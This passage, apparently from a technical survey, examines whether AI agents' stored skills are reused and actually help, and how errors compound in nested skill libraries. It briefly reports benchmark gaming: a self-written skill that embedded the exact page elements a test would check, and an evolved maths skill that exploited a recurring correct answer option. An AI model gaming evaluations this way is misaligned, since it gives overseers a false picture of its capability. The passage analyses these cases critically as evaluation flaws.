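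Zhang and colleagues then changed the subject matter between training and testing. In one test, they trained the system to compare examples of writing style and tested it on maths problems. In another, they trained it on opinions on Twitter and tested it on errors in language-model transcripts. The RLM's training carried over best in all three tests of this kind.

By Park's definitions, the first set of experiments measures length generalisation. The second changes the skill inside each call but splits up the task in the same way. Yuan's and Park's tests require the model to arrange familiar skills in a new order, but neither of these sets does. Zhang and colleagues report a closer case, in which the harness calls an entire learned solver as one part of a larger task.

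They also trained RLM-27B on easier, artificial exercises that imitate what a single call receives inside the harness. On eight difficult benchmarks, it did 26.9% better on average than Qwen3.8-27B and used about half as many tokens. Both models ran in the same harness, so this gain came from the weights.

A harness can therefore supply a combination that the weights lack, as long as the task splits into parts the model can handle and the model has learned how to split it. But a harness can't supply a missing skill, so if the model hasn't learned g, a separate call to compute g won't help.

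## Do agents reuse the skills they store, and does it help?

People often run together four claims about stored skills. Each one needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the skill | The skill appears in the model's prompt |
| The agent used the skill | The agent called its code or followed its instructions |
| The agent reused the skill | It used the skill in a task other than the one it was learned from |
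| The skill caused the improvement | The same agent does worse on the same tasks without it |

Suppose the accounts agent completes 60 of 100 tasks without a library and 70 with one. With the library, it retrieves a skill in 90 tasks, uses one in 40 and reuses one in 4. Reuse can explain at most four of the ten extra successes, so at least six must have another cause, such as more attempts or luck. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the support a skill describes and the support an agent uses during a task.

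A fair test of the last claim needs four things:

- A no-skill baseline, with the same model and harness working on the same tasks.
- Equal compute. Writing, retrieving and reading skills all take computation, which the baseline could spend on extra attempts.
- A logged count of reuse, because a higher score doesn't show where the improvement came from.
- Tasks that nobody used to write the skill. Otherwise the skill may simply contain the answers.

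Compute matters most when a program can check whether an answer is correct, because the agent can then keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 5%, six attempts solve about 26% of problems. A skill library that uses six times as much compute per attempt therefore has to solve more than 26% of problems in one attempt to beat retrying without it.

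### LEGO-Prover and TroVE

Two early systems for mathematics show how a score can rise without the agent reusing its stored skills. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks formal mathematics. Its skills are lemmas, small proven results that can serve as steps in larger proofs. One part of the system uses retrieved lemmas to write proofs, while another writes new lemmas and adapts old ones.

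Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. They then gave each problem its own separate library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

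Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tested TroVE, which stores Python functions for solving maths questions. TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and chooses the most common answer. Five of the programs use the library, five create a new function and five do neither. Over 3,201 questions, TroVE stored 15 functions of its own, but only three correct solutions reused any of them. Two used a test for prime numbers and one used a test for perfect squares. When the researchers replaced the five library programs with more of the other two kinds, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. The benefit originally reported for TroVE probably came from choosing the most common answer among many attempts.

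The questions may have offered little to reuse. They vary widely, and Python's standard libraries already contain many of the functions they share.

#### Soft reuse

*LEGO-Prover* argued that many lemmas help as examples even if the model can't copy them directly. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this explanation with gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o and o3-mini.

Over three runs, gpt-4o-mini found 189 proofs. The prompts for those proofs contained 583 different lemmas. Thirteen of the proofs included a retrieved lemma word for word, and no lemma appeared this way in more than one proof. This count would miss a lemma written for one problem and used only in another, but the model used so few lemmas directly that such cases can't have been common.

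Soft use means that a proof contains a stored lemma with some changes. Soft reuse means that this happens in more than one proof. To measure it, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted how many of a lemma's tokens (here, pieces of text separated by spaces) someone would have to delete or replace to find the lemma inside the proof. Extra tokens cost nothing, because a lemma is usually a small part of a longer proof. Written as a similarity score, the measure is

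similarity = 1 − (tokens deleted or replaced ÷ tokens in the lemma).

Here is an invented example:

```
stored lemma    for real x , x * x >= 0
in the proof    for real y , y * y >= 0
```

Three of the nine tokens differ, so the similarity is 67%. The reasoning is identical, so the measure can understate soft use when a model renames its variables.

Proofs about similar topics also share words by chance, so the researchers compared the retrieved lemmas with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. Retrieved lemmas were more likely to match one proof closely, which is evidence of soft use. But they were no more likely than the others to match two proofs, so the researchers found no sign of soft reuse.

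#### Equal compute

The baseline was Draft-Sketch-Prove, in which the model turns an informal proof into a formal one without a library. Using price as a stand-in for compute, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a baseline attempt with gpt-4o-mini or gpt-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. They tested the more expensive models on only part of the problem set, so the rows below are not comparable with one another.

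| Model and share of problems | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| gpt-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| gpt-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With gpt-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover did worse even before the adjustment for compute. With gpt-4o and o3-mini, it seemed to have an advantage, which disappeared at equal compute.

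Giving LEGO-Prover fewer attempts could be unfair, because a library may need time to become useful. So the researchers also ran the baseline longer, until it cost about as much as the full LEGO-Prover runs. The baseline stayed well ahead with gpt-4o-mini, and the two were about equal with gpt-4o. The researchers couldn't afford the same test with o3-mini.

Neither system trained its model to reuse anything, and all these models are now old. Some later agents, such as SCAFFOLD's, do reuse skills. But LEGO-Prover's original scores could not have revealed that its library was going unused.

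### Curated and self-generated skills

The most extensive evidence that skills can help comes from skills that people wrote. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with three attempts per task. The models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

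Skills helped most when a task depended on a specialised procedure. In one task, agents had to find monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With a skill that gave the standard distribution used by American hydrologists and the code to fit it, they succeeded in 68.5%. Gains averaged 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models can already use more of the methods.

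These figures don't show what an average skill would do for an average task, because the reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference and selected high-quality skills. The experiment also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may have come from giving the agents more text to read. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the benchmark, where the gain was a similar 16.2 points across seven combinations of model and harness, and they call for independent replication on other benchmarks.

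Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. They told each agent to read the task and write skills for it, but not to solve it directly. A new session then attempted the task with those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

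All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. But they wrote those skills before practising the task, whereas Voyager and SAGE store procedures that have already run. The result is therefore evidence against having agents write advice before they practise, and we can infer little from it about skills distilled from successful attempts.

Li and colleagues looked at some of the runs with the largest differences to find out what went wrong. With Codex and Gemini, 10 of 12 runs showed no sign that the agent had opened the skills. If those runs are typical, bad advice can't explain most of the 11-point drop on these two harnesses, because an agent can't be misled by skills it hasn't read. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took time away from the task.

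Skills that the agent did read could also be wrong. In a task that involved calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the generated skill included a unit conversion that made the result wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against this conversion. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that interpretation of the units as well, so it is less clear that the generated skill was wrong.

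The clearest success for a self-generated skill came from leaked test information. The agent wrote the skill in the test environment and included the exact page elements that the test would check. The second session therefore started with some of the answers. A fair test needs tasks that nobody used to write the skill.

#### How many skills to supply

Tasks with four or more curated skills benefited less than tasks with fewer:

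| Skills supplied | Tasks | No skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| 4 or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that extra skills may add work or give conflicting advice. But the rows contain different tasks, and a task that needs five skills may be hard for other reasons, so the pattern doesn't show that removing skills from a task would help. Their finding that very long skills added only 0.7 points has the same problem, and it is based on just five tasks.

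Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Sometimes the agent followed a complicated procedure when a simple one would have worked, and sometimes it abandoned a better approach of its own.

### Software engineering

Public skills for software work seem to help much less. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 of them. For each skill, a model wrote ten tasks that the skill should help with, set in a real code repository. Four combinations of harness and model each attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The combinations were Codex with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi-K2.6, and Claude Code with Kimi-K2.6 or Haiku 4.5.

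Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks the code passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. The effect was statistically significant for six of the 98 skills, of which four helped and two did harm. With only ten tasks per skill, the test could easily miss a modest benefit.

It could also find effects that aren't there. At the usual 5% threshold, up to about five of 98 useless skills would look significant by chance, so six significant results are weak evidence that any particular skill matters. In a few cases, the agents' actions are better evidence. The most helpful skill explained how to manage a program's settings with a library called Viper, and raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. The agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 without it. In the other runs, they often wrote their own, less reliable code.

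A relevant skill can also lead an agent away from its instructions. One task required four files in a folder named ci. The skill contained a suitable template, but its first line named a different folder, and Haiku 4.5 put the files there. The code failed 14 of the 16 checks, while the code written without the skill passed them all.

Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and harness. With Kimi-K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills seemed to help in one harness and hurt in the other, but random variation could explain some of these reversals, since it often changes the sign of an effect close to zero. A skill for running software tests provides stronger evidence. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the necessary tools on four of ten tasks without the skill and on all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three combinations of model and harness already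 installed the tools almost every time, and the skill did not consistently help them.

Several differences between the benchmarks could explain why SkillsBench found an 11.6-point gain on software tasks and SWE-Skills-Bench found almost none. SkillsBench excluded tasks where skills made no measurable difference. SWE-Skills-Bench used easier tasks, and in a third of its pairs both runs passed every check, leaving no room for improvement. It also gave partial credit, whereas SkillsBench counted a task as a success only if the agent passed every check.

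SkillsBench supplies the relevant skills and SWE-Skills-Bench loads the right one directly, so neither tests whether an agent can choose well from a large library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a planned comparison of a hand-picked skill, automatic choice from a library and no skill, with and without memory of earlier work.

### Skills that evolve from experience

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested skills built from an agent's own attempts. They built the skills with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, then gave the same skills to Qwen, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

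One method, Trace2Skill, starts with a human-written skill of 17 to 85 words. Qwen attempts some training tasks and revises the skill using records of its successes and failures. The system keeps the revised skill only if it scores higher than the original on a small set of validation tasks. Jin and colleagues made this comparison on six of their seven benchmarks, all but the spreadsheet one, and report that the revised skill failed to score higher on five of the six.

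| Benchmark | Human-written, validation | Evolved, validation | Evolved minus human-written, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSB SOP (following procedures) | 40% | 35% | −12.8 |
| Hotpot FullWiki (questions that need search) | 55% | 50% | +11.6 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 80% | 75% | −5.9 |
| Amazon SOP (following procedures) | 0% | 0% | −5.1 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 10% | 10% | −0.4 |
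| LiveMath (mathematics) | 30% | 80% | not compared |

The last column gives the difference in points on a larger set of tasks, with Qwen as the agent. These results show how unreliable a small admission check can be. The validation sets contained only 10 or 20 tasks, so a difference of 5 percentage points was a single task. For Hotpot FullWiki, that one task led the system to reject a skill that did 11.6 points better on the larger set. The differences for Amazon SOP and SimpleQA were within the margin of error. On SQuAD, the score fell when only exact answers counted, and rose slightly, within the margin of error, when partly correct answers also counted.

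On LiveMath, the apparent exception, the evolved skill raised Qwen's overall accuracy from about 35% to 56% by using a shortcut. One answer option recurs in the benchmark and is correct whenever it appears. The skill raised accuracy from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option, but lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark doesn't reveal this kind of shortcut.

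#### A skill that broke a stronger model

SkillOpt, another method in the experiment, repeatedly edits a skill to raise its score on training tasks. Jin and colleagues used it with Qwen to build a skill for Hotpot Context, where the agent answers questions from supplied passages. When they gave the skill to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell from 62.0% to 13.6%.

With the skill, a correct answer still appeared somewhere in 74.1% of the stronger model's responses, compared with 76.8% without it. But the skill made the model fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A harness that could detect missing answers and ask again did not help, because the answer field was never empty or badly formed. With the harness, the score fell slightly further, to 12.2%.

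Jin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the model that built the skill, but their other results suggest a more complicated explanation. In the harness that could ask again, the skill also hurt Qwen, the model that built it, lowering its score from 59.7% to 47.9%. Moving to a stronger model didn't always break the skill either. In the simpler harness where GPT-5.6 Sol first failed, Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with the skill (68.2%) than without it (66.2%).

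#### Benefits that depend on the harness

The starting skill for SQuAD is an 18-word instruction to give the shortest answer from the passage. It raised Qwen's score by 66.2 points in a minimal harness, but by only 2.2 points in a harness that already required a short answer and asked again if none appeared. Without the skill, Qwen's answers in the minimal harness contained the correct text 96.1% of the time, but failed because they were full sentences. Almost all of the apparent gain came from formatting, which the harness could supply by itself.

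On UCSB SOP, by contrast, a SkillOpt skill kept its benefit in three of the four harnesses. Without the skill, the agent made a payment even when a required condition was not met. The payment went through without an error message, so the harness gave the agent no sign of the mistake. The skill added the missing check and raised Qwen's score by 13 to 15 points. In the fourth harness, which also had the agent review and revise its work, the gain was only 3.6 points.

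Learning from experience can't give an agent facts it never had. On SimpleQA, a skill built from facts in Qwen's training examples raised accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.3%. Accuracy reached 60.0% when a skill prompted the model to ask for missing information and the harness supplied passages from the relevant sources. It reached 72.0% without a skill when the harness supplied passages with every question.

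### Success, cost or both

Stored skills are most likely to help an agent succeed when it doesn't know the procedure, such as the standard method for estimating floods or the check to make before a payment. If the agent can work out the procedure itself, a stored version can still save time, as in Voyager's new-world tests. SkillCraft also found savings, while SkillFlow found both gains and losses.

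In SkillsBench, success rose without running time increasing substantially. Jin and colleagues found a much worse trade-off. Skills that Qwen wrote in a single step typically doubled the number of tokens used, and SkillOpt's skills nearly doubled it. In most comparisons, the score changed by less than five points. The short human-written skills increased token use by about 4%, while the 2,603-word LiveMath skill increased it by 195%.

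Whether a skill saves tokens overall depends on how often the agent uses it. Suppose writing and testing a skill costs W tokens, each use saves s, and keeping the skill available costs r on every task. If the agent uses it in a share u of its tasks, the total saving after N tasks is

N(us − r) − W.

Suppose creating a skill takes 20,000 tokens, each use saves 3,000, and keeping the skill available adds 500 to every task. If the agent uses the skill in half of its tasks, it saves an average of 1,000 tokens per task and makes up for the initial 20,000 after 20 tasks. If it uses the skill in one task out of ten, it uses an average of 200 more tokens per task than it would without the skill, so it never makes up for the initial 20,000.

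## Why do errors compound when skills are stacked?

Suppose a top skill calls three skills, and each of those calls three more. Using the top skill once then takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 skill runs. If all N runs must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that the whole task succeeds is r^N. The table shows how this chance changes with more layers. The values of r, like the probabilities in later models, are illustrations, not measurements.

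| Nesting depth | Skill runs (N) | Success at r = 0.99 | Success at r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 3 | 13 | 88% | 51% |
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 13% |

The formula depends on the number of runs, not the number of layers. The skill monthly_report has a depth of only 3. With fifty invoices, though, it runs match_invoice and read_invoice fifty times each, so N = 101. At r = 0.99, only 36% of such reports would be free of mistakes.

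If a check after each run catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per run falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all 13 runs succeed rises from 51% to 88%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to s:

N ≈ ln(s) / ln(r)

If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps when that probability is 95%, 69 steps when it is 99%, and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. Once per-step accuracy is high, a small improvement therefore allows much longer tasks at the same overall success rate.

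A repair rate of 80% may be optimistic, though. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the step where a failed run went wrong. None did well in every domain. On software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B picked the exact step only 17.9% and 19.1% of the time. Finding the step was far harder than judging whether a run had failed, and it got harder as runs got longer. This is a reason to check each skill's result as soon as the skill finishes, when there are fewer steps to search.

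### Where the simple model fails

Runs of the same code often fail together. In the 13-run example, the nine runs at the bottom might all use one function. In the extreme case, all nine succeed together 95% of the time and fail together otherwise, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, instead of 51%. The average number of wrong results is the same as before, but the bottom nine runs now produce theirs all at once.

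Shared faults also keep voting from correcting errors. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 99.3% of the time. But running a faulty function three times on the same invoice gives the same wrong answer three times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting at every step so that GPT-4.1-mini could complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. The system also threw out badly formatted answers, partly to reduce the effect of correlated errors.

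Some errors don't matter. If read_invoice misspells a supplier's name and nothing later uses the name, the report can still be correct. If half of all errors are harmless, r effectively rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the 13-run task succeeds 72% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) applies a similar argument to the tokens a model writes. It divides n tokens into k "key" tokens, which carry most of the risk, and the rest:

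P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. If e_non is close to zero, a longer text is much riskier only if it contains more key tokens. Similarly, ten more skills for formatting a table may add less risk than one skill that chooses a bank account.

Agents can also recover from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance at each step of picking up an error and becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance at each step of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% avoid failure for that long.

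The same paper suggests that agents miss many chances to recover. Claude annotated 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. However, the sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice and fix an error.

### When stacking reduces errors

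The formula r^N treats every added skill as another risk, but it leaves out the mistakes an agent can make when it has no stored skill and has to work out the same steps itself.

An agent might need to make 40 decisions to complete a task, with a 98% chance of getting each one right. Four stored skills could each replace ten of those decisions. If choosing a skill and its inputs counts as one decision, the agent would still have four to make.

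| Method | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No stored skills | 0.98⁴⁰ | 45% |
| Four skills, each 99% reliable | 0.98⁴ × 0.99⁴ | 89% |
| Four skills, each 80% reliable | 0.98⁴ × 0.80⁴ | 38% |

Each skill replaces ten decisions with one, so it helps if it is more reliable than the other nine decisions in a row. If each decision succeeds 98% of the time, all nine succeed with probability 0.98⁹, or 83%. In practice, the skill may need to be more reliable than that, because an agent working step by step sees each intermediate result and can correct it, while a mistake inside a function may stay hidden.

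### Stored errors

Trying again may fix a run-time error, but it won't fix a stored one. If each attempt fails independently 5% of the time, two attempts both fail only 0.25% of the time. But the first draft of read_invoice always returns "EUR", so it gets a dollar invoice wrong every time the agent runs the report.

How many such faults end up in a library depends on the candidates and the admission check. Suppose that 30% of candidate skills are faulty, and that the check passes 20% of faulty candidates and 90% of sound ones. For 1,000 candidates:

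| | Candidates | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 300 | 60 |
| Sound | 700 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 |

The share of stored skills that are faulty is 60/690, or 8.7%. If a new skill calls five stored skills, chosen independently, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is

1 − (1 − 0.087)⁵ ≈ 37%.

With no admission check, it would be 83%.

The new skill must also pass the admission check, which will catch some of these problems. Suppose skills are built in several layers, with the same check at each layer, and each new skill calls five skills from the layer below and has a 30% chance of a fault of its own. A skill counts as faulty if it has its own fault or calls a faulty skill.

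| Nesting depth | Faulty candidates | Faulty stored skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 56% | 22% |
| 3 | 79% | 46% |

The check is equally accurate at every depth, but it receives more faulty candidates as depth increases. To keep the faulty share of stored skills at 8.7% at depth 2, it would have to pass only about 7% of faulty candidates instead of 20%.

This model is pessimistic in some ways. A fault in read_invoice does not harm a skill that uses only the supplier's name, and each new use of an old skill is another chance to discover its faults. Real skills also share components such as read_invoice, so their faults are clustered instead of independent. Only experiments with real skill hierarchies can show how much these effects matter.

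### When skills don't fit together

Two skills can pass their own tests and still fail when the agent runs one after the other. Suppose one skill searches for a purchase order and leaves the website's date filter set to March. The next skill counts unpaid orders. It passed its tests on a freshly opened page with no filter, but now it counts only unpaid orders from March.

Both skills were 100% reliable in testing, so r^N predicts that they will always work together. In this sequence, they always fail. A correct formula has to take account of what each skill leaves behind:

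P(all succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds | state after first) × …

SCALAR's agent had this problem when it finished collecting iron but was low on health and next to a monster. A skill contract can help by stating the conditions a skill needs at the start.

#### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a similar mismatch in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. One of their tests was a racing game. A learner trained on recordings of a good driver may never see how to get back from the edge of the track, so its training is of little help once a mistake takes it there.

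Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

expected cost of learner ≤ expected cost of expert + T²ε.

The chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once is at most Tε. If it does, the total cost is at most T, because each of the T steps costs at most 1. Departures therefore contribute at most Tε × T = T²ε to the expected cost.

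With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second.

The bound describes the worst case. Errors do grow quadratically on some tasks, but on many others a learner can recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the analysis concerns a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The theorem also concerns a policy trained by imitation, so it doesn't apply directly to a library of Python functions. But testing skills only from clean starting states creates the same gap between testing and use.

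#### How DAgger changes the bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to close this gap. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
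3. Have the expert label each state with the action it would take there.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the learner, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the bound becomes

expected cost of learner ≤ expected cost of expert + uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the states from the learner's own runs. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always limit the damage to three steps, u = 3. With T = 100 and ε′ = 0.1%, uTε′ is 0.3, compared with 10 in the earlier example, though the constant adds to the 0.3.

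If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger could teach an agent to clear a leftover date filter, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. DAgger also needs an expert who can label the right action in unfamiliar states, and a learner able to follow those labels.

Ross and colleagues also describe an older method, forward training, that is closer to stacking skills. It trains a separate policy for each step, using the states that the earlier policies produce. An agent could borrow this idea by testing match_invoice on the actual output of read_invoice, including its mistakes, rather than on clean examples. The agent would have to repeat the test whenever read_invoice changed.

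Researchers have applied DAgger to language-model agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a student and a teacher model take turns within the same run, and the student learns from the teacher's choices. On software-engineering tasks, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.3% and an 8-billion-parameter student scored 29.8%. The smaller student beat published agents twice its size, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DAgger because those agents may have differed in other ways. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a simpler scheme, in which the expert takes over at a random point in the student's run.

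### When a model sees its own mistakes

A language model's context usually includes its own earlier answers, so a mistake can affect even later steps that don't need the wrong result. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

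All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, whereas the simple model assumes it stays constant.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, including in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest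 that a model trained to produce a likely continuation of its context will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 thinking models, which reason in a separate block of text before answering, did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The harness also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led them to handle each turn independently.

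Thinking models also handled many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If errors were independent, that would be about one error per 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one per 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of the failures from GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that after an agent made a tool call outside the usual path to a solution, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too.

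#### Tests on newer models

Later work suggests that thinking doesn't always prevent this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, told them to check it, and had them write their own solution. The table shows average accuracy on 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 math contest.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in context |
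|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models lost much less accuracy than the others, and on some other contests they lost none. Telling the open models outright that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. The result may differ from Sinha's because the type of mistake was different. In Sinha's test, the context contained wrong answers to earlier steps, while in Cheng's it contained a complete wrong argument about the current problem, which gives the model more to copy.

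*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports larger drops, 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, when earlier mistakes stay in the conversation, for models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The newest models still perform worse as the number of dependent steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. On 13-step sequences, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what they scored on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in the Codex harness. The test doesn't show how much of the decline comes from models seeing their own errors, because longer scenes may be harder for other reasons.

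#### What to keep in the context

Removing a model's old answers from its context can improve its later ones. In Sinha's task, Gemma3-12B did better when it saw only the most recent turns, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found cases where removing a model's earlier responses let it solve maths problems it otherwise got wrong. This works only if later steps don't need the missing text. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss could carry a calculation through 196 dependent tool calls when the harness returned its earlier reasoning at each turn, but its success rate collapsed when the harness removed that reasoning.

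A harness can store important values separately and supply them when needed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B number the entries in a ledger, then secretly raised one of its numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually at the next entry.

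When a code skill stores a result in a variable, the model avoids copying errors because it doesn't have to copy the value from one step to the next. But if a skill such as read_invoice returns the wrong currency, the variable carries that mistake into every later step that uses it.

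## What happens when skill hierarchies deepen or an early skill is wrong?

Nesting skills leaves an agent with fewer decisions to make but lets one stored error affect more skills. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether nesting helps by running the same agents with no skills, with a flat library, and with a library whose skills could call one another.

### SkillCraft

SkillCraft has 126 tasks in 21 families. In each family, the agent collects the same kind of information about several items, such as cat breeds, cocktails or code repositories. Easy tasks have three items and need three tool calls per item, medium tasks have four items and need four calls per item, and hard tasks have five items and need five calls per item. An agent that works step by step makes 9 to 25 calls per task. A task counts as a success if the output earns at least 90% of the available points.

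The agent manages its library through four operations: save_skill, get_skill (which shows a skill's code), list_skills and execute_skill. A three-stage verifier checks the skills:

1. When the agent saves a skill, the verifier rejects code with syntax errors.
2. When a skill crashes, the verifier returns the error message and the inputs, so that the agent can correct the code.
3. After a run, the verifier rejects the skill if more than half of its output fields are unknown, empty or zero.

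No stage compares the output with a correct answer. According to Chen and colleagues, a skill has to run successfully before it enters the library, but in the transcripts they print, the agents save skills first and run them afterwards. In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3.2 saved a cocktail skill that failed on its first run with a syntax error.

With a flat library, all eight models completed more tasks than without skills. The gains ranged from one task for Kimi-K2-Thinking to 17 for GLM-4.7. If skills made no difference, each model would be about as likely to do worse as better, and all eight would improve only about once in 256 experiments. The models also used 11% to 79% fewer tokens.

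Most of that saving probably comes from writing code rather than storing it. On a subset of 48 tasks, Chen and colleagues also had agents write a script for a single task, run it and throw it away.

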